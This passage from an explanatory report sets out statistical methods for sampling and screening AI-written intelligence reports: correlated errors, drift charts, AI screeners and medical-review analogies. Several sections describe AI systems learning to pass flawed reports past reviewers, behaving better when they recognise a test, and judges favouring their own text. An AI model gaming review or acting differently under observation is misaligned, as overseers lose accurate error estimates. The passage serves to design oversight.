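A baseline of this size gives little protection against rare failures. If reviewers read 200 reports outside the high-risk tier and find no serious failure, up to about 1.5% of the 98,000, or nearly 1,500 reports, could still contain one. If four serious failures a month fall outside the tier, reviewers will read one about every ten years. Moving all 1,000 readings to the baseline would shorten that to about two years, but the agency would lose most of its chance of catching the six failures inside the tier.

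## What if errors are linked, or the AI system changes?

An analyst who misreads a source usually spoils one report, but an AI system can repeat the misreading in every report that uses the source. Thousands of the invented agency's 100,000 monthly assessments may share a model version or a prompt (the agency's written instructions to the model), and hundreds may rely on the same intercepted message. Mistakes can also spread from one report to others. If Monday's assessment wrongly puts a missile brigade near a border, and the AI system consults earlier assessments as it writes, it may treat the brigade's presence there as an established fact in Tuesday's reports.

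Linked errors can make 1,000 readings much less informative about the error rate. They can also make a single find far more useful.

### What 1,000 linked readings are worth

Suppose the month's reports fall into 5,000 groups of 20, and each group relies on its own set of sources. To save time, reviewers pick 50 groups at random and read all 20 reports in each, so they open each set of sources only once. They still read 1,000 reports, but after the first few in a group they can partly predict the rest.

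The loss depends on *r*, the correlation between errors in two reports from the same group. If 3% of all reports are faulty and *r* is 0.3, a report has a 32% chance of being faulty when another report from its group is.

Now let *m* be the number of reports that reviewers read in each group. The variance of a group's error count has *m* terms for the individual reports and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs of reports, and each pair term is *r* times as large as an individual one. Compared with independent readings, the variance is therefore larger by a factor of

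$$\frac{m+m(m-1)r}{m}=1+(m-1)r$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 20 readings per group and *r* at 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The agency's 1,000 readings therefore give only as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 6.7). If reviewers find errors in 3% of the sample, the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 7%, instead of 2.0% to 4.3%.

The table shows how many independent readings 1,000 linked ones are worth.

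| Reports read per group | Groups | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 952 | 769 | 556 |
| 5 | 200 | 833 | 455 | 238 |
| 20 | 50 | 513 | 149 | 62 |
| 100 | 10 | 168 | 33 | 12 |

If *r* is 0.3, reading 20 reports together would have to be nearly seven times as fast as reading them separately to make up for the lost information. A random draw of 1,000 reports from the full list avoids this problem, and the reports would come from about 910 different groups.

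Linked errors are harder to avoid when the agency wants to know its AI systems' long-run error rate. Suppose this month's 100,000 reports came from just 50 prompts, with 2,000 reports each, and next month's will come from 50 new prompts. A random sample would contain about 20 reports per prompt. It would measure this month's error rate as precisely as before, but it would again provide only as much evidence about the long-run rate as about 149 independent readings. Reading all 100,000 reports would raise that to only about 167, because the agency would still have tried only 50 prompts.

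The agency can estimate *r* from its own samples if it records the model version, prompt and sources behind every report. *r* probably depends on the kind of error. Fake citations may be almost uncorrelated if the model invents new ones each time, but a lying informant could affect every report that relies on him.

### One find can expose a whole group

Suppose forged documents have misled the AI system in five of the 5,000 groups, so that all 20 reports in each are wrong. If reviewers read every report in 50 groups, they have about a 5% chance of reading a wrong one. If they read one report from each of 1,000 groups, the chance is 67%. If only one report in each bad group were wrong, both plans would have about a 5% chance. An agency that wants to discover unknown faults should therefore spread its reading across as many groups as it can.

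Once reviewers recognise a forgery, they can look up every other report that used it. If they catch one of 20 linked reports before release, the agency can hold back all 20, so a 1% sample can stop more than 1% of linked failures.

### Would several models make different mistakes?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that dividing the work among several companies' models would reduce linked errors less than an agency might expect.

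*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company, so better models may not make more varied errors.

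Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose.

The design-effect formula also applies to groups of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

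Forecasting is closer to intelligence work, and errors there seem to be more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on 568 questions with known outcomes. Human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

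Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 3%, this is 0.09% if errors are independent, 0.85% if their correlation is 0.26 and 1.1% if it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. They tested 15 models, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models across families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to only 8.9%, and with a different type of classifier the share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

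The agency can't use any of these correlations as *r* in its own sample, because they are for different models on the same question, whereas *r* is for different reports in the same group. But they suggest that two models' reports on the same event belong in one group, even if different companies built the models.

### Why an estimate expires

A sample is evidence about the AI system that wrote it. If the agency changes the model or the prompt, or a new war changes the subject matter, last month's 3% applies to a kind of report the agency no longer produces.

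Tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, show how much can change. Its 3,000-question test of factual knowledge measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

An upgrade can make guessing more or less common. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. But in September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that the rate fell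 from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

Changing the questions can matter as much as changing the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier set of questions. The rate fell to 4% after the company removed some questions, revised others and added new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved. Likewise, if an agency gave its AI systems a new subject, one model's error rate could change a great deal and another's hardly at all.

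These rates don't measure errors in intelligence reports. The questions test what a model remembers, and a system that writes from documents may guess less. The guessing rate also isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. On the earlier questions, GPT-6 Astra gave more correct answers than Argon (63% against 50%), but it also gave more wrong ones (about 19% of all questions against 7.5%) because it guessed much more.

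A model can even change while its name stays the same. Companies that run openly available models for customers may introduce bugs or simplify the calculations to save money. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with copies run by its publisher, Artificial Analysis, and 24 of the services scored measurably lower. The agency would have to record changes to its servers and software as well as to its models.

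Frequent upgrades make it almost impossible to gather enough evidence about serious failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30 clean months, but GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In that time the agency's reviewers would read about 2,300 reports, and even if all of them were clean, there could still be around 130 serious failures a month. The agency could keep the old model for longer or assume that the new one resembles it, but it would need evidence for that assumption.

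### Watching for drift

Some changes come without warning. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in 1924, helps to distinguish them from chance. The agency plots each month's error rate and investigates if a point falls outside

$$p\pm3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the usual error rate and *n* is the number of readings. With a usual error rate of 3% and 1,000 readings, the limits are about 1.4% and 4.6%, so 47 or more faulty reports in a month would trigger an investigation. If nothing had changed, a false alarm would occur once every few decades.

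If the true rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the chart would probably show it within a month. A rise to 4% would have only about a 15% chance of triggering an alarm in any month, so detecting it would take around seven months on average. In that time, the AI systems would write some 7,000 more faulty reports than they would have at 3%.

A cumulative sum chart reacts faster to small, lasting changes. For example, each month the agency could subtract 35 from the number of faulty reports and add the result to a running total. It would reset the total to zero whenever it went negative, and investigate when it exceeded 15. This would usually detect the rise to 4% in three or four months, with similarly few false alarms.

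Neither chart works well for serious failures, because reviewers see so few. If the AI systems produce the usual ten a month, Shewhart's rule would trigger an investigation when reviewers found two in the same month. If the rate doubled to 20 a month, reviewers would take nearly five years on average to find two in the same month, and the AI systems would have produced more than 1,100 serious failures by then. Even after a tenfold rise, the average wait would be almost four months. The agency might do better to investigate every serious failure it finds.

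Linked errors also make the charts less reliable. If the output comes from 50 new prompts every month, with *r* at 0.3, the error rate will vary far more between months than the formula allows. The agency would get frequent false alarms unless it multiplied the width of the limits by the square root of the design effect. That would raise the upper limit from 4.6% to about 7.2%, and a doubling of the error rate to 6% would then trigger an alarm in only about one month out of four.

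A change on the chart may also come from the reviewers, who might have become stricter or more tired. To help check for this, the agency could mix a few reports from past months into their work without telling them which ones.

### Why selection must be unpredictable

So far we have assumed that the AI system's errors don't depend on how the agency reviews them. Game theorists dropped this kind of assumption in the 1960s, when they developed inspection games to study how countries might verify arms-control treaties. In the simplest version, one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to inspect.

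Imagine that a contractor runs the AI systems and can save an amount *b* on each report by skipping an expensive check of the sources. If reviewers catch the contractor doing so, it pays a penalty *c*. With a chance *q* of getting caught, the contractor's average gain from skipping a check is

$$(1-q)b-qc$$

Skipping a check stops being worthwhile when *q*, the chance that the skip is caught, reaches $b/(b+c)$, where *b* is the saving from skipping and *c* is the penalty if caught. If reviewers read 1% of reports and recognise every skipped check in them, the penalty has to be at least 99 times the saving. If they recognise only 60%, it has to be at least about 166 times the saving.

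These figures assume that the contractor can't tell which reports the agency will read. If reviewers take every hundredth report, the contractor can check the sources for those and skip the other 99. Reviewers would do as much work as before and find nothing wrong, so no penalty would be large enough to help. The agency should therefore choose its sample at random after the reports are finished.

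Risk-based selection reduces this protection. In the earlier two-tier plan, a report outside the high-risk tier had about a 0.2% chance of selection, so to deter the contractor from skipping a check on such a report, the penalty would have to be about 490 times what the contractor saves by skipping it. The contractor could also try to move reports out of the high-risk tier. For example, if low stated confidence makes review more likely, the contractor has a reason to make the AI system sound more confident.

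### Training on reviewers' verdicts

An AI system can adapt to review without anyone intending it to. This can happen when developers train it on reviewers' verdicts, which are an obvious source of training data. Such training rewards the system for reports that reviewers pass, including faulty ones they failed to recognise.

The reviewers described earlier catch 90% of obvious false citations and 30% of subtle ones. When the two kinds are equally common, their sensitivity is 60%, so if they find errors in 1.8% of reports, they can correctly infer a rate of 3%.

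Suppose that after training, only 0.2% of reports contain an obvious false citation but 3% contain a subtle one, so the true rate has risen to 3.2%. Reviewers now find errors in only about 1.1% of reports. If the agency still assumes a sensitivity of 60%, it will estimate a rate of 1.8%, a large apparent improvement even though the reports have become slightly worse.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2024. They used a standard method based on human preferences to train language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The models became no better at the tasks, but people checking the answers under time limits approved more of the wrong ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's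 impression, and it concerns AI graders rather than human ones.

The same thing can happen without any training, if staff keep rewriting a prompt until fewer reports fail review. An agency can partly protect itself by withholding the verdicts on its random baseline from whoever trains the model or writes the prompts. It could also have different people check a small part of the baseline much more thoroughly, opening every source. The errors they find that the ordinary reviewers missed would show whether sensitivity had fallen.

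### Models that recognise a test

Developers often test a model on invented assignments before they use it, and models sometimes remark that an assignment looks like a test. Anthropic reported this about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary work, so a good result could be misleading. These remarks reveal only some such cases, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

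Sampling real output partly answers this worry. If the agency draws its sample at random after the AI system has written the month's 100,000 reports, the system has no way to write more carefully for the 1,000 in the sample than for the other 99,000. It might write carefully because any report could be reviewed, but then the unread reports would benefit too.

The agency loses this protection if it reruns old assignments, as the forecasting method for rare failures requires, because the model may notice that the events are out of date. The protection is also weak in unusual situations. If a model wrote sound reports in peacetime but unreliable ones when war seemed close, years of random samples might contain hardly any of the unreliable reports.

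## Can AI check every report before people do?

An agency with too few reviewers could have another AI system screen all 100,000 of the month's reports and have people read the ones it flags. If each report has ten citations, the screener could compare all one million with their sources, while the agency's seven reviewers could check about 10,000. This wider coverage is a large advantage if the screener's verdicts are reasonably accurate.

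### What agencies have planned and tested

The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One. SCSP, an American think tank, made an earlier argument for the idea in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which came out of workshops it held with an Australian think tank. Participants called editing and review a core function but found it slow and inefficient. SCSP argued that if authors could use AI to check their own sourcing and analysis, agencies would presumably need fewer layers of management review. It also suggested that people might need to spot-check randomly selected inputs when they cannot verify an AI system's findings directly.

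There seems to be no published test of how well an AI system grades reports against ICD 203. The closest study tested AI as a writer. In that study, described in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's rating scale to grade text from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and logic. A model that describes sources badly might still detect the same fault in another writer's report, but an agency would have to test that. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit treats verifying AI text against ICD 203 as an open research question.

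IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has been working on something similar since 2023. IARPA's *REASON* describes a program to build software that comments on the evidence and reasoning in an analyst's draft, much as a grammar checker comments on sentences. IARPA planned independent tests of the software. Rieber, the program's manager, told DefenseScoop that checking reasoning was harder than checking grammar because real-life reasoning about complex issues has no formal rules.

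Some faults can be checked with fairly clear rules. For example, a screener that can open the sources could check whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a benchmark for a similar task, in which a model judges whether claims are faithful to a research report. Hidden assumptions are much harder to check, so a screener might catch false citations very well but miss nearly all mistaken assumptions.

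### Too many flags

Suppose 3,000 of the month's 100,000 reports contain a false citation, and the screener has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It sorts the reports like this:

| | Faulty reports | Sound reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 4,850 | 7,550 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 92,150 | 92,450 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The screener flags over seven times as many reports as people can read. Reading every flagged report would take about 50 reviewers. Even without false alarms, the 2,700 correct flags would be more than the reviewers can handle.

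The screener still makes reviewers' work far more productive. About 36% of flagged reports are faulty, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them at random find about 358 faulty ones, compared with 30 in a random sample of the same size from the whole output. If the screener flags serious failures as reliably as other faults, it flags nine of the month's ten serious failures, and the chance that reviewers read at least one rises from 9.6% to about 72%. Reviewers may also be more alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

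Reviewers could catch more faulty reports if the screener flagged fewer reports, even if it missed more of the faulty ones. Suppose the agency raises the screener's threshold for flagging, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 99%. The screener now flags 2,770 reports, of which 1,800 are faulty, and reviewers who read 1,000 of them find about 650 faulty reports instead of 358. The screener misses 1,200 faulty reports instead of 300, but this matters little when reviewers can't read all the flagged reports.

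With the original screener, the agency also has to decide what to do with the 6,550 flagged reports that nobody reads. If it releases them, about 2,340 of them will be faulty. If it withholds them, the only faulty reports that go out are the 300 the screener didn't flag, but it also withholds about 4,200 sound reports, one of which could be a correct warning of an attack. The agency could send flagged reports back to the writing system for automatic revision, but some revisions might get past the screener without removing the fault.

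### Why people must also read unflagged reports

If reviewers read only flagged reports, they can learn how many flags are correct but not how many faulty reports the screener missed. The flagged reports could look the same whether it missed 300 or 3,000. To estimate that number, the agency has to read a random sample of the unflagged reports, as some courts require for documents that lawyers' software has set aside.

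That sample has to be fairly large because unflagged reports are rarely faulty. At the assumed rate of 0.3%, a sample of 200 would contain no faulty reports in about half of all months. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 200 reports is compatible with nearly 1,400 missed faults, which would make the screener's sensitivity about 66% instead of 90%.

Reviewers who know the screener passed a report may also read it less carefully. The agency could reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged reports and hiding the screener's verdicts until reviewers have recorded their own.

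### Correcting 100,000 AI verdicts with 1,000 human ones

The screener flags 7.55% of reports when only 3% are faulty. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general way to correct this kind of bias. People check a small random sample, measure the average difference between the AI verdicts and their own, and subtract it from the average AI verdict on all reports.

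Let $f_i$ be 1 if the screener flags report *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the report is really faulty. With *N* reports in all and *n* that people have read, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j)$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random reports and find 48 false alarms and three faults that the screener missed. The rectifier is (48 − 3) / 1,000, or 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting it from 7.55% gives a corrected estimate of 3.05%.

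The 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the differences between AI and human verdicts, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the AI verdicts. The second fraction hardly matters because *N* is so large. In this example the margin is ±1.4 points. The same 1,000 human readings alone would give ±1.1 points, so using the AI verdicts makes the estimate less precise.

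This happens because the screener misclassifies 5.15% of reports, mostly through false alarms, while only 3% of reports are faulty. With a specificity of 99%, it would misclassify only 1.27%, and the margin would shrink to ±0.7 points. Those 1,000 readings would then give an estimate as precise as about 2,200 ordinary ones.

A later method, *PPI++* (2023), gives the AI verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

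$$\hat p=\bar y+\lambda(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{read}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the error rate that people found in their sample, $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all reports that the screener flagged, and $\bar f_{\text{read}}$ is the share it flagged among those that people read. If the sample contains a larger share of flagged reports than the full set does, the formula lowers the estimate. Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves the screener out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best weight for the agency's screener is about 0.35, which reduces the margin to ±0.9 points.

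*PPI++* includes a real example of the same problem, using satellite-based predictions of deforestation in the Amazon. When people had labeled a large share of the regions, ignoring the predictions worked better than the original method, and the adjusted weight worked better than either. But choosing the weight from the same small sample used for the estimate can make the interval too narrow. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that, in experiments with few human labels, intervals from one such version contained the true value less often than ordinary ones. Choosing the weight on one part of the sample and applying it to another largely fixed this in at least one experiment.

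### Reading more where the screener is unsure

In a purely random sample, over 90% of the reports people read are unflagged, and nearly all of those are sound. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead have people check more of the cases where the AI system is uncertain. If the system gives a report a probability *p* of being faulty, they measure the uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0.02 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The chance that a person reads a report is proportional to this uncertainty.

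Their estimator combines the rectifier with the inverse-probability weighting that the agency would use for risk-based selection:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i+(y_i-f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that a person reads report *i*, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person reads it and 0 if not. For an unread report, the formula uses the screener's verdict. If a person reads a report that had a 1 in 14 chance of selection and overturns the verdict, that correction counts 14 times. When every report has the same chance of selection, the formula becomes the original prediction-powered estimate.

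The agency's screener gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so every report in a pile has the same chance of selection. If the agency knew the screener's error rates, its best split under this formula would be about 535 flagged reports and 465 unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers find 344 false alarms among the 535 flagged reports and two faulty reports among the 465 unflagged ones. Each false alarm represents about 14 reports and each missed fault about 199, so the estimated number of faulty reports is 7,550 − 4,855 + 398, or about 3,090, which is 3.1% of the output.

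| Use of 1,000 human readings | Margin of error | Faulty reports people find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the screener | ±1.1 points | 30 |
| Random sample, original correction | ±1.4 points | 30 |
| Random sample, adjusted weight | ±0.9 points | 30 |
| 535 flagged and 465 unflagged, active inference | ±0.7 points | 193 |
| Flagged reports only | No overall estimate | 358 |

Active inference gives the narrowest margin here and finds six times as many faulty reports as a random sample. Zrnic and Candès report larger gains in their own experiments on public opinion, census and protein data, where it could save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need. The saving depends on how well the AI system predicts when it is likely to be wrong.

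Either method can give a valid interval even if the AI screener is inaccurate, but the interval will be wider. As with risk-based selection, every report needs a known chance of selection above zero. If the screener rates a report as certain to be sound, the uncertainty rule gives that report no chance of selection, so the agency should set a minimum chance. The sample also has to be large enough for the usual approximations to work, and the screener can't have been trained on the human verdicts that the agency uses to correct it.

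Both methods also treat the human verdict as correct. If reviewers noticed only 60% of false citations, they would count about 11 of the screener's 27 correct flags in a random sample as false alarms. The original correction would then reduce the estimate from 3% to about 1.8%.

### When the agency reuses old human checks

Checking 1,000 reports every month is expensive, so an agency may want to measure how well its screener works once and reuse the result. Researchers who use AI systems to grade other models' answers also have to decide whether to reuse a measurement, and two recent papers differ on how safe that is.

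Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They show that it stays unbiased when the error rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the agency's true error rate doubles to 6%. Its screener would then flag 10.1% of reports, and the formula would give (0.101 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 6%. Subtracting the old average difference of 4.55 points would give a slightly low estimate of 5.55%.

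Lee and colleagues also provide an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. The correction can remove more precision than the AI verdicts add. By their formula, at a 3% error rate, a screener with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 97.3% on both to beat human readings alone. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

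Fiedler questions whether a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it grades a different model. He had two AI judges mark answers by two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and scored each judge by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that does no better than chance scores 0, and the agency's imagined screener would score 0.85.

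| Judge | Gemma, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics | Gemma, biology | Qwen, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, the comparison could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence. He recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately on each model before trusting a comparison.

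The agency could make the same mistake when it upgrades its writing system. If the new system's false citations are subtler, the screener will catch a smaller share of them, and using its old sensitivity figure will make the estimated error rate too low, as an outdated figure for human reviewers would. The agency would have to measure the screener's sensitivity again whenever the writing system changed, even if the screener stayed the same.

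### Do screeners share the writer's blind spots?

Fiedler cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. Those figures don't transfer to checking citations, and models have improved since, but they are a reason not to assume 90% sensitivity.

Some AI judges also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above those of other writers. The preference was stronger in models the researchers had trained to recognise their own text. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. These experiments used models much older than today's, and a judge that prefers a familiar style won't necessarily pass a false citation. Fiedler's results are inconclusive, because Gemma 4 did badly at marking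 an older related model's biology answers, but so did Mistral Large, so those answers may have been harder to mark.

The best argument for an AI screener is that checking can be easier than writing. A model that misstates a source while drafting five pages may spot the mistake when its only task is to compare one sentence with one document. Even a copy of the model that wrote the report could usefully screen for such errors. The agency would be foolish to leave a million citations unchecked because the checker is imperfect.

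The argument is much weaker when the writer and the screener share a false assumption. If both assume that a foreign leader would never risk war, the screener will probably accept a report based on that assumption and might even flag one that contradicts it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that writing with AI can push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and a screener that treats unusual judgments as errors would push in the same direction. Screening with another company's model may help only a little, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

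Suppose that, for this reason, the screener flags only one of the month's ten serious failures. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged reports would see an average of 0.13 serious failures a month, barely more than the 0.1 in a random sample. The screener could still flag 90% of false citations, so its overall record would look excellent.

A human-read sample can correct the estimated error rate for many of these biases, as long as the human readers don't share them. If the screener favours the writer's text, the sample will contain more missed faults and the correction will raise the estimate. But the agency may learn from the corrected estimate only that about 300 of the 92,450 unflagged reports are faulty, not which ones.

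A report whose errors the screener misses may be less likely to reach a human reader than under random sampling. Suppose the screener had read the Chinese ship's cargo manifest and misidentified the cargo just as the chatbot did. In a random sample of all reports, the chance that a person would read that assessment is 1%. Under the plan with 535 flagged and 465 unflagged readings, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and if people read only flagged reports, no one would read it.

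## What has happened in other fields that review by sample?

Nobody seems to have published results from sampled review of AI-written intelligence. But medical laboratories have reread a small share of their work for decades, and lawyers have had to test the documents that software discards. More recently, a software company doubled its output with AI and recorded what happened to review.

### Rereading a tenth of cervical smears

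In a cervical smear test, a technician examines cells from a woman's cervix under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Most slides are normal. If the technician marks an abnormal slide as negative, the woman may go untreated for years.

The federal regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, require US laboratories that screen for cervical cancer to reread at least 10% of the cases their technicians called negative. These must include some cases chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average risk of the cancer, and the laboratory must finish rereading them before it reports their results. A supervisor confirms every slide that a technician called abnormal. This is similar to having people read every report that a screener flags and a tenth of those it passes.

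Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, measured how many missed cases are found by rereading a random 10% of smears. They compared this with rereading negative smears from patients with clinical risk factors, and with rapid prescreening, in which someone looks briefly at every smear before the ordinary full reading. The comparison covered 6,135 smears over a year.

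| Method | Missed cases found | Time taken, relative to random review |
|---|---|---|
| Reread a random 10% of negatives | 7 | 1 |
| Reread negatives from high-risk patients | 32 | 2 |
| Look briefly at every smear | 132 | 2 |

Ordinary screening alone found 71.3% of the abnormal smears. The brief look raised that to 92.2%, while neither kind of selective rereading made a significant difference. These percentages imply about 630 abnormal smears, of which ordinary screening missed about 180. Even a perfect rereading of a random tenth of the smears would have found only about 18 of those.

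### A quick look at every slide

Other laboratories do the quick review after the full reading. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of this method. Based on the pooled figures, a rapid review of 100,000 slides would find about 180 abnormal ones that the first reader had missed, while a full rereading of a random 10,000 would find about 38. Rapid review found 7.9 times as many of the most serious precancerous changes as full rereading did.

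A full reading was still better on any one slide. If rereading a tenth of the slides finds 38 missed cases, rereading all of them would find about 380, so the rapid look caught slightly less than half of what full rereading would have. It found more missed cases in total because it covered ten times as many slides.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that when the programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used rapid review. The recommended time was 60 seconds a slide, though practice varied. At least two laboratories tested their reviewers with planted abnormal slides.

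One study suggests that a quick look at every slide may miss most serious errors. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) covered 3,067 slides that a public laboratory in São Paulo had first read as negative. A 60-second look at each slide found 77 abnormal ones, and a full rereading of 370 found 22. But the quick look found only five high-grade changes, and the full rereading found four. If the 370 slides were typical, about 33 of the 3,067 would have been high-grade, and the quick look would have missed most of them. That estimate is based on only four slides, however, and Schenck's pooled figures support the opposite conclusion.

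A more general problem with these studies is that they count a missed slide only if a second reader recognises it. Gill (2012) wrote in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a US advisory committee, that "the worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." Suppose two laboratories each receive 1,000 abnormal smears and reread all their negatives. In the first, technicians find 900 of the abnormal smears and the second readers find half of the other 100. In the second, technicians find 700 and the second readers find an eighth of the other 300. Both laboratories would calculate that their technicians had missed about 5%, although the true figures are 10% and 30%.

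Gill, an independent consultant, cites a laboratory that reread 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 technicians. He thinks such results come from poor rereading, and he doubts that rapid review brings lasting improvement. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* says, however, that rapid review could give reasonable early warning of a weak technician if the reviewers are properly certified, though it remains a second subjective opinion that no tissue sample has confirmed.

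Software can also choose which slides people reread. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested a device that scored each slide and sent roughly the top 10% for rereading. Patten worked for the company that made it. Across 14,914 cases at six centres, missed abnormalities were three to five times as common in the selected slides as in a random sample. The selected slides included 35% of all the missed cases, and 52% of those with at least a low-grade lesion. This is much better than rereading a random tenth, but the rest of the missed cases would have been reported as negative.

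The case for checking everything quickly is even stronger at the invented agency, because its reviewers read 1% of the output instead of 10%. If they recognise 60% of the false citations they read, they find about 18 of the month's 3,000 in a random sample. A quick check of all 100,000 reports would find about 30, even if it caught only one false citation in a hundred.

People probably couldn't do this check, though. At a minute per report it would occupy 11 reviewers, and a minute is enough to scan a slide but not to open ten sources. Rapid review also wrongly flagged about 2.8% of normal slides in Schenck's studies. At that rate, the agency would need another 18 reviewers to read about 2,700 sound reports in full. The smear studies therefore support using an AI screener for the quick check, provided its false-alarm rate is low.

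### Documents that no lawyer reads

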